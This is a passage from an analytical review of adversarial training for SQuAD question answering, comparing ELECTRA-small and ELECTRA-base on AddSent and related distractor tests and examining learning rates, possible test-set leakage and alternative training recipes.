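With Clark and colleagues' rates, η × d is 0.0003 × 256 = 0.0768 for ELECTRA-small and 0.0001 × 768 = 0.0768 for ELECTRA-base. The two products are equal, so a step changes the scores of both encoders by similar amounts. At a shared learning rate, a step would change ELECTRA-small's scores by only a third as much. (This is a rough argument about the output stage alone, but the layers below also add up products over their width.)

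Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh trained ELECTRA-base with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the 80-20 mixture and 3 × 10⁻⁵ in their other ELECTRA-base runs. They give no rate for the runs that compare mixing ratios on ELECTRA-small. If they used similar values, ELECTRA-small trained at a fifteenth to a tenth of the rate Clark and colleagues chose for it, and ELECTRA-base at a fifth to a third of the rate they chose for that model. Both would have learned slowly, but the low rate would have held ELECTRA-small back more.

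A low learning rate does little harm if training is long enough. According to GitLink's model description *electra small finetuned squadv1*, ELECTRA-small reached 77.70 EM at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ after ten epochs on the whole SQuAD training set. That is about 54,700 steps at a batch size of 16. At the same batch size, three epochs take about 1,670 steps on the 80-20 mixture, which has an estimated 8,895 examples, and about 670 on the 50-50 mixture. An encoder that learns slowly would therefore have had the least time to learn at the ratios where ELECTRA-small collapsed.

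This would be a limit on how far training got, and a limit on capacity only in the weakest sense. Training losses could help settle this, but the researchers do not report them. If ELECTRA-small's loss was still falling at the end of the third epoch, the model needed more steps or larger ones.

### Test questions in the training data

The small encoder scored low, and ELECTRA-base improved on both tests. The main concern about ELECTRA-base's improvement is that the model may have trained on questions from the tests.

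AddSent has no training set, and the loading script in Hugging Face's *Adversarial Examples for SQuAD* (2020) provides it only as a validation split, so Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh had to divide it themselves to train on it. They do not document how, but their scores give some indication.

The researchers almost certainly trained the encoders on half of AddSent's 3,560 rows and tested them on the other half. An exact-match score is the number of rows answered correctly divided by the number tested, and all fourteen AddSent scores they report after adversarial training are whole numbers out of 1,780, rounded to two decimals. For example, ELECTRA-base's score of 88.43% is 1,574/1,780, and its best score, 89.89%, is 1,600/1,780. If they had tested on all 3,560 rows, each score would have had only an even chance of fitting this pattern, and the chance that all fourteen did would be 1 in 16,384.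 The training counts also support a half split, since 1,780 AddSent rows and 715 new examples make the 2,495 that they report, although they give the number of AddSent rows as 1,779.

ELECTRA-base's score before adversarial training, 68.90%, cannot come from 1,780 rows, because the nearest fractions round to 68.88% and 68.93%. It can come from 3,560 rows, since 2,453/3,560 rounds to 68.90%. The scores before and after training therefore come from different sets of rows. This probably matters little, since a random half of the file would typically differ from the whole by about a point, and the gain was 19.53 points.

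How they chose the halves matters much more. Because AddSent holds several versions of most questions, a typical row has about three siblings that share its question, its correct answer and all of its passage except the last sentence. Suppose the researchers assigned rows to the two halves at random. Each sibling of a test row then has an even chance of landing in the training half, and the chance that at least one does is

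1 − (1/2)³ = 7/8

An encoder that has memorized the answer from a sibling row in the training set can get the test row right even if it cannot recognize a distractor. Splitting the file in the middle instead would cause almost no leakage, because the file is organized by article.

ELECTRA-small scored higher on AddSent than on SQuAD at four of the five ratios, including 80-20, even though AddSent's questions are a random sample of SQuAD's development questions and most of its rows contain a distractor. Training on rows built from the same questions as the test rows would explain this reversal. The reversal might also have occurred because the questions with several distractors happened to be easy.

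The clean score is also in doubt because the researchers report 10,570 SQuAD training examples, the same number that Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for SQuAD* lists for the development set, on which they measured clean accuracy. They may have trained on the development set by mistake, or they may have sampled from the real training set and written down the wrong figure.

ELECTRA-base's score of 89.97 EM makes the first possibility hard to dismiss. Clark and colleagues give an expected EM of 86.8 for ELECTRA-base in the notes to their released code, and the researchers' own ELECTRA-base scored 85.46 after training on SQuAD alone. An encoder that started from pretrained weights and was trained on 10,570 ordinary passages, an eighth of the training set, would not normally beat one trained on the full set. If it started from the SQuAD-trained weights instead, it is not obvious why training again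 on the same passages would add 4.51 points.

Leakage through AddSent cannot explain the whole gain. AddSent covers 1,000 of the 10,570 development questions, or 9.5%, and ELECTRA-base answered 14.54% of development questions incorrectly before adversarial training. Even if training on AddSent rows had corrected every mistake on those 1,000 questions, the clean score would have risen by only about 1.4 points. Training on the whole development set could explain the remaining 3 points, and it would also put every AddSent question into the training data in its original form, however the researchers divided the AddSent file.

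One objection to this is that ELECTRA-small presumably trained on the same kind of mixture, so memorizing test questions should have raised its clean score above 62.85. The objection is weaker if ELECTRA-small learned slowly, because an encoder has to fit its training data before it can benefit from having seen the test questions. In that case, the comparison would mainly show that the larger encoder memorizes faster. But nobody outside the project can confirm that the training and test data overlapped, because the split is undocumented and the only evidence is one suspicious number and one unusually high score.

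### Pretraining

ELECTRA-base also used more compute in pretraining. For the encoders they released, which their paper calls Small++ and Base++, Clark and colleagues report 3.3 × 10¹⁹ and 3.3 × 10²⁰ operations, a ratio of 10. They pretrained both for four million steps on a larger collection of text than they used for the earlier versions. Those versions took 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations for ELECTRA-small and 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for ELECTRA-base, a ratio of about 45.

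Part of this difference comes from size itself, because a wider network needs more operations per token. But ELECTRA-base was also trained with batches twice as large, so it processed about twice as many sequences in the same number of steps. More pretraining can improve an encoder even when its parameter count stays the same. The original ELECTRA-base scored 84.5 EM on SQuAD, while the released version, trained with about five times the compute and on more varied text, has an expected score of 86.8.

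The pretraining method also seems to affect robustness. RoBERTa, like BERT, learns by predicting hidden words. *Models in the Loop* (2021) reports that ELECTRA did considerably better than RoBERTa on AddSent and AddOneSent when both were trained only on SQuAD.

Pretraining more plausibly explains ELECTRA-base's 14.91-point lead on AddSent before adversarial training than ELECTRA-small's collapse afterwards. A less thoroughly pretrained encoder may need more examples to learn a task, but the released ELECTRA-small had enough pretraining to reach 78 EM on SQuAD.

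### Few runs, and figures that disagree

The researchers write that 80-20 "proved optimal across both model scales", but they report no other ratio for ELECTRA-base, so their results can't show that 80-20 was optimal for that model. If ELECTRA-small collapsed at 70-30 because it had too few parameters, ELECTRA-base should tolerate a larger adversarial share. If it collapsed because the mixture was too small, ELECTRA-base might also deteriorate at 70-30, though perhaps less. A single ELECTRA-base run at 50-50 would have helped distinguish these explanations.

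They also acknowledge that limited computing power restricted the number of runs per configuration and the search for good training settings. They report one score per configuration and no measure of variation. Clark and colleagues warn in the notes to their code that scores can vary considerably across fine-tuning runs of the same pretrained encoder, so they report medians.

A difference of 15 points is unlikely to be noise of this kind, but many of the smaller differences could be. On 1,780 test rows, the 0.50-point gain from the training method for negation is 9 more correct rows, and the 1.46-point gain from the method for entities is 26 more. Since several rows often share a question, different answers to a handful of questions could produce either gain.

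ELECTRA-small's AddSent score before adversarial training is also inconsistent. The headline score is 53.99 EM, which agrees with the researchers' breakdown by question type, where 1,716 of 3,194 answers are correct (53.7%). But their breakdown by question complexity, which covers all 3,560 rows, has only 1,471 correct answers (41.3%). A subset of the rows cannot contain more correct answers than the whole, so the two breakdowns must come from different predictions or different ways of scoring.

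The choice between them affects the comparison. If 41.3 were right, adversarial training at 80-20 would have added about 25 points to ELECTRA-small's AddSent score, compared with 19.53 for ELECTRA-base, so the smaller encoder would have gained more robustness.

Results from Chen and Tanrikulu help to settle the question. Their ELECTRA-small, also trained only on SQuAD, answered 45.2% of the AddOneSent rows with distractors correctly and 74.7% of the others. If AddSent has 1,000 original rows and 2,560 altered ones, the same rates would give

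(1,000 × 0.747 + 2,560 × 0.452) / 3,560 = 53.5%

This is close to the headline figure, so the mistake is probably in the breakdown by complexity. Unfortunately, the 2,089 errors used in the paper's analysis of negation and entity substitution match that breakdown exactly.

Other inconsistencies matter less to the question of size but add to the impression that the paper was assembled from different stages of a project. The conclusion refers to 200 failures in six patterns, but the analysis has 2,089 errors in ten. The abstract mentions three targeted training methods, but the paper describes two.

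### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A better experiment could start by using the AddSent program to add distractor sentences to the end of SQuAD's training passages, as Jia and Liang did in 2017 and as *Power in Numbers* (2024) describes for ELECTRA-small. This would provide tens of thousands of adversarial examples that share no questions with either test. If the experiment has to use AddSent's human-corrected sentences, it should split them by article so that no passage appears in both the training and test sets.

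The next step is to hold the amount of data constant. *A Few More Examples May Be Worth Billions of Parameters* (2021) describes earlier studies that scaled up either the number of parameters or the number of labeled examples while keeping the other fixed, and the same discipline is needed here. Every mixture might have 10,000 examples whatever its ratio. Each would also need a control run on its ordinary passages alone, because a 50-50 mixture of that size has 5,000 of them and an 80-20 mixture has 8,000. For an encoder of width w and an adversarial share a, the trade-off is then

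T(w, a) = clean EM of the control − clean EM of the mixture

Both runs use the same ordinary passages, so T measures how much the adversarial examples reduce performance. The experiment should measure T once starting from pretrained weights and once starting from SQuAD-trained weights.

Learning rates need tuning for each encoder and each mixture. Liu and colleagues tuned older models in a similar way, trying four rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² for each number of adversarial examples. They stopped training when the score on the original development set had not improved for five epochs. They then reported the rate with the best score on the adversarial test set, which slightly inflates the result. Choosing the rate on a separate validation set would avoid this.

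Two encoders are too few to establish a trend. A series of encoders with different widths but the same depth and pretraining text is feasible, because Clark and colleagues trained ELECTRA at widths of 128, 256, 384, 512 and 768 to compare it with BERT on GLUE, and their code has a setting for the width. Pretraining the original ELECTRA-small took four days on one GPU. An encoder for question answering would take longer, because the default setting uses sequences of 128 tokens, which Clark and colleagues consider unsuitable for that task. Each configuration also needs several runs with different random seeds.

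The possible causes predict different results:

| Possible cause | Status in the 2026 study | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few parameters | Inferred by the researchers | T stays well above zero at width 256 with the best learning rate, and shrinks steadily as width grows |
| Learning rate too low | Rate for ELECTRA-small unknown | T at width 256 disappears at a higher rate or with more steps |
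| Too little data | Mixture sizes inferred | The control scores as low as the mixture |
| Starting weights | Unknown for ELECTRA-small; pretrained weights likelier | The drop from 78 EM appears only when training starts from pretrained weights |
| Shared questions | Division of AddSent into halves nearly certain; overlap unknown | ELECTRA-base's gains shrink when training and test articles are separate |
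| More pretraining | Established for the released encoders | A small encoder with longer pretraining closes part of the gap |

Several of these causes may act together, and a low learning rate would hurt performance most where data is scarce. A full version of the experiment would take hundreds of fine-tuning runs, but these are quick, since ELECTRA-base needed less than 15 minutes for one.

The most useful runs need no new pretraining. An ELECTRA-small that already scores about 78 EM on SQuAD would be trained on an 80-20 mixture built from SQuAD's training passages, at several learning rates up to 3 × 10⁻⁴. If its clean score stayed near 78 while its AddSent score rose, a larger encoder would have no trade-off to remove.

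## The same small encoder under other training recipes

Several studies come close to this experiment by keeping ELECTRA-small and changing what it trains on. Most come from the University of Texas at Austin, probably because of an assignment in its course *CS378 Natural Language Processing*. Students have to find the shortcuts a model has learned from a dataset and try to remove them. The assignment recommends ELECTRA-small because it takes little compute to run, and suggests remedies such as adversarial training, debiasing and selecting training examples. As a result, there are several training recipes for ELECTRA-small but hardly any results for a larger encoder trained the same way.

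### Inoculation and its three outcomes

Liu and colleagues call their diagnostic method inoculation because it exposes a trained model to a small dose of difficult examples. If the model's scores on the original and difficult examples both stay the same, they attribute the problem to the model. If the original score falls, they suspect a conflict between the two sets of examples. In the most favorable outcome, the difficult score rises to about the level of the original score, which does not fall. In that case, the model was capable of handling such examples all along, but its training data lacked them.

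They found all three in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. One difficult test adds the words "and false is not true" to the second sentence. After training on only 100 of these examples, the ESIM model recovered over 90% of the score it had lost, and its score on the original test stayed high. Training on misspelled words barely changed either score. On a test of numerical reasoning, 100 examples were enough to close the gap, but ESIM's score on the original test dropped substantially. The model had probably not learned arithmetic, since three simple rules about phrases such as "more than" label 82% of the numerical test correctly.

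Results on Adversarial SQuAD were similar. With 400 examples, BiDAF closed more than 60% of the gap between its clean and adversarial F1, but its clean score fell by about 7%. QANet, another model of that period, behaved similarly.

A drop in the original score is hard to attribute to model size because it could have other causes. The model may have too few parameters for both kinds of passage, but the datasets may also conflict, or the model may forget what it learned earlier because the extra training contains no ordinary passages. Telling these explanations apart would require inoculating a larger model with the same examples.

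### ELECTRA-small after 500 to 700 examples

Chen and Tanrikulu inoculated ELECTRA-small with 100 to 700 rows of AddOneSent. They took an encoder trained on SQuAD for three epochs and trained it on the new rows for one more. They chose the rows in three ways: at random, only from those with distractors, or by how ambiguous they were for the encoder. The table shows EM for the best version of each method.

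| Inoculation | SQuAD | AddOneSent | AddOneSent, sentences shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.54 | 63.63 | 61.55 | 42.35 |
| 700 random rows | 76.39 | 74.60 | 66.98 | 40.50 |
| 700 rows with distractors | 75.53 | 75.43 | 68.27 | 38.17 |
| 500 ambiguous rows | 75.78 | 76.89 | 68.16 | 39.58 |

The encoder inoculated with random rows gained 10.97 points on AddOneSent and lost 2.15 on SQuAD. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's 80-20 encoder made a similar adversarial gain but lost about 15 points on clean data. It would give more correct answers than the original encoder only if over half the passages in an application resembled AddSent. The encoder inoculated with random rows would do so if about 16% resembled AddOneSent.

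AddOneSent is the easier test, however, and its public file contains a larger share of unaltered passages, which raises plain averages over the rows. A rough conversion is possible, because Chen and Tanrikulu report that inoculation raised accuracy by 24.9 points on rows with distractors, to about 70.1%, and by 3 points on the others, to about 77.7%. If AddSent has 1,000 original rows and 2,560 altered ones, the same rates would give

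(1,000 × 0.777 + 2,560 × 0.701) / 3,560 = 72.2%

This score is higher than the 66.57 that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh report for the same encoder, and the clean score is 13 points higher. The easier test therefore does not explain why inoculation seems to lower the clean score so much less.

### How to find ambiguous examples

The third way of choosing rows comes from Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*. They record how a model's predictions for each training example change during training. If p₁, …, p_E are the probabilities that the model gives the correct label of an example after each of E epochs, the example's confidence and variability are

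μ = (1/E) Σₑ pₑ

σ = √[(1/E) Σₑ (pₑ − μ)²]

An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.29, which makes it ambiguous. If the probability is above 0.9 from the start, the variability is close to zero and the example is easy to learn. Examples with low confidence and low variability are hard to learn, and many of them have wrong labels.

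Chen and Tanrikulu replaced the probability with the F1 of the predicted answer. They trained their encoder on AddOneSent for five epochs, calculated the variance of each row's F1 across epochs, and selected the rows with the highest variance. Many of these rows had distractors, so the selection favored the rows that inoculation is supposed to teach the model to handle.

The reported results conflict, so it is unclear how much the selection helped. In the summary of results, 500 ambiguous rows beat 700 random ones by 2.29 points on AddOneSent. But the breakdown by question type gives the ambiguous version a total of 74.6%, the summary's figure for random rows. If 74.6% is correct, the only advantage of ambiguous rows is that 500 of them did as well as 700 random ones.

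### Training rows in the test

Chen and Tanrikulu do not describe a separate test set, and their scores suggest they had none. Their 76.89% for ambiguous rows is 1,374 correct answers out of 1,787, the number of rows in the Hugging Face file. If they had set aside the 500 training rows, 1,287 would have remained, and no whole number of correct answers out of 1,287 rounds to 76.89%. They almost certainly tested the encoder partly on rows it had just trained on. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their fine-tuning examples from a separate training split.

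Memorization seems unlikely to account for the whole gain, although it could. A random sample of 700 rows would include about 255 that the original encoder got wrong, and the number of correct answers rose by only 196. But the encoder saw each row once, so that single pass would have had to fix most of its mistakes on those rows and none elsewhere.

The clean score has the same problem to a lesser degree, because AddOneSent uses questions from SQuAD's development set. The 700 random rows cover at most 6.6% of that set. Learning every answer in those rows would have raised the encoder's clean score by only about 1.4 points, so the true clean loss could be around 3.5 points instead of 2.15.

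TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with less tidy source texts, is a check independent of these rows. The encoder lost 1.85 points there after training on random rows, 2.77 after ambiguous rows and 4.18 when every row had a distractor. These losses are close to those on SQuAD, so overlap with the development set is probably not hiding a large decline.

The shuffled version of AddOneSent tests whether the encoder has learned only where distractors appear. About half of the gain from ambiguous rows (6.61 of 13.26 points) remained after shuffling, which Chen and Tanrikulu take as a sign that the encoder learned more than position. But it also became more sensitive to position, since shuffling lowered its score by 2.08 points before inoculation and by 8.73 afterwards. It had probably learned in part to discount the last sentence, a shortcut that Jia and Liang had already found in 2017.

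### Selecting from SQuAD alone

If ambiguous examples are so useful, training on just the ambiguous part of SQuAD might make adversarial examples unnecessary. Swayamdipta and colleagues had some success with this approach, training RoBERTa-large, a much larger encoder, on selected thirds of several datasets. In a simplified version of SQuAD, where the model only decides whether a sentence contains the answer, selection raised accuracy on adversarial examples by over 2 points, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary ones.

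Mandal (2025), in *When is dataset cartography ineffective?*, tried it on ELECTRA-small and the full task of marking answers. A random third of SQuAD serves as the control, so that every selected subset competes with one of about the same size. These are the EM scores:

| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 78.33 | 53.73 | 63.07 |
| Random third | 73.67 | 48.03 | 58.37 |
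| Easy third | 72.97 | 46.57 | 56.59 |
| Ambiguous third | 73.15 | 45.65 | 56.58 |
| Hard third | 67.28 | 45.73 | 53.72 |

(Mandal's captions for the two adversarial tests appear to be swapped, judging by the scores for the full dataset. The columns here follow the scores.)

The random third did best on all three tests, except that the hard third had a slightly higher F1 on AddSent (56.56 against 55.14), though with a lower EM. Training on the hard third seems to have taught the encoder to find roughly the right part of the passage but mark the wrong answer boundaries. Mandal ran each configuration once, so differences of a point or two mean little, but nothing in the table suggests a benefit over random selection.

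Mandal suggests that the shortcuts in SQuAD are subtler than those in language inference, where selection had worked before, and that SQuAD examples vary more in difficulty. The encoder that selected the examples may also have been too weak. Du, Gatt and Nguyen (2023), in *FTFT*, used small encoders to choose language inference training examples for a large one, DeBERTaV3-large. The large encoder scored 59.90% on the first round of an adversarial test when trained on all the data. When trained on only a third of the data, selected as ambiguous, it scored 60.75% if ELECTRA-base made the selection and 50.68% if ELECTRA-small did. So a larger encoder can be better at identifying useful examples, an advantage unrelated to its capacity to store them. It is uncertain whether this carries over to SQuAD, since Du and colleagues did not test question answering and the encoder they trained on the selected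 examples was always large.

### Softer targets and more datasets

Another recipe without adversarial examples improved ELECTRA-small on both kinds of passage. Wang and Lee (2026) combined three methods in *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework*. One was knowledge distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible start and end of the answer, instead of learning only which start and end are correct. The teachers here were also ELECTRA-small encoders, so the student did not learn from a larger model.

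Debiasing then weakens the training signal from questions that a shortcut can answer. A model deliberately limited to the shortcut answers each question. The bias weight β is the probability that model gives the correct answer if it gets the question right, and zero otherwise. The teacher's probabilities p are then smoothed to p^(1−β) and rescaled to add up to 1. For example, if the teacher gives two candidates 0.9 and 0.1 and β = 0.8, the student's targets become 0.61 and 0.39, so the student is trained to be much less confident on that question. This method classifies 61.9% of SQuAD examples as biased.

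Finally, Wang and Lee added other question-answering datasets, each with its own teacher. The EM scores rose as follows:

| Training | SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, SQuAD only | 78.1 | 52.8 | 62.5 |
| Distilled and debiased, SQuAD only | 79.0 | 53.5 | 63.1 |
| The same with HotpotQA added | 78.9 | 55.0 | 64.1 |
| The same with five datasets in all | 79.9 | 55.0 | 64.4 |

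The gains are small, and the largest that Wang and Lee report is 2.6 points of F1 on AddSent. The final encoder corrected seven of 100 errors they had examined earlier, but none of the 14 that confused one name with another. They ran no version with distillation but without debiasing, so the effect of the first step cannot be attributed to either alone.

With four more datasets in training, ELECTRA-small's clean SQuAD score was 0.9 points higher than that of the debiased version trained on SQuAD alone. If SQuAD had already used up the encoder's capacity, the score should have fallen, so the encoder evidently had room to learn more question answering. Handling distractors might still require something that the other datasets don't.

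### Keeping all of SQuAD in the mixture

Chang's student report has the recipe closest to Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's. Chang trained ELECTRA-small for three epochs on the entire SQuAD training set plus AddSent examples repeated five times each. AddSent EM rose from 50.1 to 72.5 and AddOneSent EM from 60.1 to 76.5. If the adversarial examples were the 3,560 public rows, they made up about 17% of the mixture, close to the 80-20 ratio. The main difference would then be that Chang used roughly 88,000 ordinary examples instead of perhaps 7,000.

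Chang notes that adversarial training typically lowers clean accuracy but gives no clean score for this encoder, so the result can't be used to assess a trade-off. It is also unclear whether the training examples share questions with the test. In a similar project, *Dataset Artifacts in Language Models*, nez0b added AddOneSent to SQuAD and raised ELECTRA-small's AddSent EM from 53.14 to 70.0, but also gave no clean score. About half of the AddSent test rows, which were supposed to be unseen, were probably in the training data, because AddOneSent takes its distractors from the same pool.

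*Power in Numbers* describes an experiment without this overlap. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote distractors for 64,280 SQuAD training passages and for separate development passages. An ELECTRA-small trained on passages with one added distractor reached 84.2 F1 on new passages of the same kind, up from 29.3. This is as good as the ordinary encoder's 83.9 on passages without distractors. Memorizing test questions therefore can't be the general explanation for such gains.

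Every encoder trained on distractors in that experiment lost some accuracy on clean passages. Those trained with four or five distractors per passage lost less than 9 F1 points and stayed above 75. Their training data contained no clean passages, which makes this a severe test of whether a small encoder loses its ability to answer questions about them.

### How much one small encoder can hold

The table lists the changes in EM for ELECTRA-small. Each is relative to ordinary training on SQuAD, except Mandal's result, which is relative to the random third.

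| Study and training | Adversarial test | Clean change | Adversarial change | Test questions in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, 80-20 mixture | AddSent | −15.31 | +12.58 | Possibly |
| Chen and Tanrikulu, 700 random rows | AddOneSent | −2.15 | +10.97 | Yes |
| Chen and Tanrikulu, 700 rows with distractors | AddOneSent | −3.01 | +11.80 | Yes |
| Chen and Tanrikulu, 500 ambiguous rows | AddOneSent | −2.76 | +13.26 | Yes |
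| Chang, all of SQuAD plus AddSent | AddSent | Not reported | +22.4 | Unclear |
| nez0b, all of SQuAD plus AddOneSent | AddSent | Not reported | +16.9 | Yes |
| Wang and Lee, five datasets | AddSent | +1.8 | +2.2 | No |
| Mandal, ambiguous third of SQuAD | AddSent | −0.52 | −2.38 | No |

Small differences in this table deserve little weight. Before any remedy, the ELECTRA-small encoders in these projects scored between 76.2 and 78.5 on SQuAD and between 50.1 and 54.0 on AddSent, although all had nominally learned the same task from the same data. The 2-point gains of Wang and Lee are no larger than that spread. But the difference between losing 2 or 3 points on clean data and losing 15 is much too large to dismiss this way.

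Chen and Tanrikulu's encoder is the best evidence that 14 million parameters are enough to avoid the larger loss. One set of weights scored about 76 on SQuAD and 77 on AddOneSent, so the architecture can represent a function that handles both. The overlap between training and test rows weakens the evidence that the encoder learned to resist distractors in general. But it doesn't support the storage explanation, because if the encoder memorized hundreds of adversarial rows and kept nearly all its clean accuracy, it had more than enough storage. This leaves only the weakest version of the capacity explanation, which is that training a small encoder may fail where training a larger one succeeds, given some starting points, mixtures and learning rates.

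The loss of 2 or 3 points may still depend on model size. None of these recipes taught ELECTRA-small to resist distractors while demonstrably keeping its full clean score, and without an ELECTRA-base inoculated on the same rows, we can't tell whether a wider encoder would have lost less. If ELECTRA-base also lost 2 or 3 points, the cause would more likely be the examples or forgetting.

A larger encoder also has an advantage on SQuAD that no change of training recipe has matched. ELECTRA-base scored 85.46 after ordinary training, while the best ELECTRA-small here, trained on five datasets with a teacher for each, reached 79.9. A small encoder can do better than a larger one on AddSent, where Chang's scored 72.5 and an ELECTRA-base that had never trained on distractors scored 68.90.

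## Attacks that were not in the training data

A model trained on AddSent examples may learn to check whether a sentence answers the question, or it may only learn to recognize the sentences AddSent adds. Its AddSent score will be high either way, so telling the two apart requires an attack that was absent from the training data. Jia and Liang tried one in 2017.

Their adversarial training had raised BiDAF's F1 on AddSent from 34.8 to 70.4. They then changed two superficial features of the attack. In the new version, AddSentMod, the distractor comes at the start of the passage instead of the end, and the fake answers come from a different list, so a question about a person gets "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean". Without adversarial training, BiDAF scores about the same on both versions. On AddSentMod, adversarial training raised its F1 only from 34.3 to 39.2. The share of the gain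 that carried over to the changed attack was therefore

(39.2 − 34.3) / (70.4 − 34.8) = 4.9 / 35.6 = 14%

### The last-sentence shortcut

Jia and Liang suggest that BiDAF had learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the fake answers that AddSent usually inserts. It probably didn't ignore the last sentence every time, because half of its training passages were unaltered and it lost only 0.7 points on ordinary passages. The last sentence of a five-sentence passage might hold about a fifth of the answers. BiDAF may have discounted the last sentence only when it repeated much of the question or contained a familiar fake answer.

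A rule of this kind needs very little capacity, because an encoder's input includes the position of every token and there are few fake answers to recognize. ELECTRA-small should be able to represent the rule as easily as ELECTRA-base.

In Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's comparison, the training and test rows both come from AddSent, with the distractor in the same place and the fake answers from the same list. ELECTRA-base's 88.43 EM could therefore reflect careful reading, a shortcut based on these patterns, or some of each, and so could ELECTRA-small's lower score. Chen and Tanrikulu's inoculated ELECTRA-small kept about half of its gain when they shuffled the sentences, so a small encoder can learn more than the distractor's position. They did not run this test on a larger encoder.

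### Varying the position and the answers

AddSentMod changes both the distractor's position and its fake answers, so BiDAF's result does not show which change mattered more. Wang and Bansal (2018) tested the two separately in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*. They also proposed a remedy, AddSentDiverse, which inserts the distractor at a random point in the passage and picks each fake answer from all SQuAD training answers of the right type. Their model was a stronger variant of BiDAF that used word vectors from ELMo, a pretrained language model. Altered examples made up 20% of the training data in both adversarial mixtures. The table shows F1.

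| Training data | SQuAD | AddSent | Distractor first | Distractor at random | AddSentMod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| SQuAD and AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| SQuAD and AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

For the model trained on AddSent, moving the distractor to the front lowered its score by 27.59 points, and changing the fake answers as well lowered it by another 5.11, so position was clearly the main shortcut. Adversarial training raised the model's score on AddSentMod by 4.89 points, almost exactly as much as it had raised BiDAF's, although the model was pretrained and scored nearly 9 points higher than BiDAF on ordinary passages. Only 13% of its gain on AddSent carried over to AddSentMod, compared with 14% for BiDAF. The stronger model's training did not generalize any better, though this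 is not a controlled test of size.

Training on AddSentDiverse largely solved the problem. It lowered the AddSent score by 2.6 points, presumably because the shortcut no longer helped, and raised scores on the other three tests to about the same level.

Further runs varied only the distractor's position during training. A model that always saw the distractor first scored 79.81 with the distractor in that place and 60.22 with it at the end. A model that always saw it in the middle scored 74.33 and 74.74 with it at the two ends, where it had never appeared in training. Training with the distractor in the middle does not teach the model to ignore the first or last sentence.

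Wang and Bansal's model, trained on a mixture with AddSentDiverse at a nominal 80-20 ratio, lost 1.16 points of F1 on clean passages. ELECTRA-small lost 15.31 points of EM at the same nominal ratio. The metrics and models differ, but so does the amount of ordinary data, since Wang and Bansal kept the whole SQuAD training set and added adversarial examples to it.

They removed most of this small loss by giving the model two extra features for each word in the question and passage. These indicated whether the other text contained a synonym or an antonym of the word, according to WordNet. With these features, adversarial training reduced clean F1 by only 0.13 points, from 84.62 to 84.49, and AddSent F1 reached 78.91. Without adversarial training the features made little difference, probably because a model that overlooks an antonym rarely loses points on ordinary SQuAD passages. The trade-off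 therefore came partly from the model's lack of information about synonyms and antonyms, which the features supplied without a larger network.

All these tests still use AddSent's basic recipe, a statement that repeats the question with a few words changed. The model trained with AddSentDiverse copes with new positions and new answers, but these tests don't measure whether it would also resist sentences built differently, such as the hedged claims and denials that Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh added to their training data.

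### Small changes to word vectors

Gradient-based adversarial training contains no distractor sentences at all, so for a model trained this way AddSent is a new attack. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training*, applied it to BERT. Finding the worst possible change to the word vectors x is too expensive, so they approximated it with a single step along the gradient g of the loss:

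x_adv = x + ε ‖x‖ g / ‖g‖

With ε set to 0.01, the step is 1% as long as the input vector. Training minimizes the sum of the losses on x and x_adv.

This improved clean accuracy at both sizes tested, and the smaller encoder gained more. BERT-base, which has about as many parameters as ELECTRA-base, rose from 81.2 to 83.6 EM on SQuAD. BERT-large, roughly three times the size, rose from 84.9 to 86.0. Neither showed a robustness-accuracy trade-off, although such small changes to the input are a mild form of the attack.

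The method helped little against distractors. The best version of BERT-large, which also used a variant of the method on questions without answers, improved from 61.0 to 63.5 F1 on AddSent and from 71.1 to 72.5 on AddOneSent. Its F1 on clean passages rose from 91.4 to 92.4. These gains removed about 6% of the remaining error on AddSent, 5% on AddOneSent and 12% on clean passages. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the better adversarial scores mostly to generally better reading.

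They found the largest gains on examples with many rare words. On SQuAD 2.0, F1 rose by 2.2 points in the group with the most rare words and by 0.9 in the group with the fewest. Their explanation is that ordinary training leaves the vectors of rare words poorly adjusted, and that the perturbations help refine them. Better vectors for rare words would not stop a model from choosing Chicago over Prague when a sentence about Tadakatsu resembles the question.

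### Questions written to beat a model

People can find weaknesses that a program like AddSent would miss. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write questions that a model would get wrong. A worker read a SQuAD passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer. The model then answered the same question. If the F1 score between the two answers was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the worker had to try again. Otherwise, the question went into the dataset once the worker's questions had passed quality checks.

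They ran this procedure against BiDAF, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, each trained on SQuAD, and collected 10,000 training, 1,000 validation and 1,000 test questions for each model. The three sets together form AdversarialQA. Workers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

AddSent adds a misleading sentence to the passage, whereas AdversarialQA leaves the passage unchanged and uses harder questions. These tend to share fewer words with the passage and to require more paraphrase, comparison or background knowledge. A model that does better on AdversarialQA has learned to answer harder questions, but it may not be better at ignoring a misleading sentence.

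The table gives F1 before and after adding all 30,000 adversarial training questions to SQuAD.

| Model and training | SQuAD | Written against BiDAF | Written against BERT | Written against RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF, SQuAD only | 70.1 | 21.3 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| BiDAF, all data | 70.4 | 27.0 | 29.2 | 27.4 |
| BERT-large, SQuAD only | 86.9 | 60.5 | 35.9 | 28.9 |
| BERT-large, all data | 87.2 | 71.0 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
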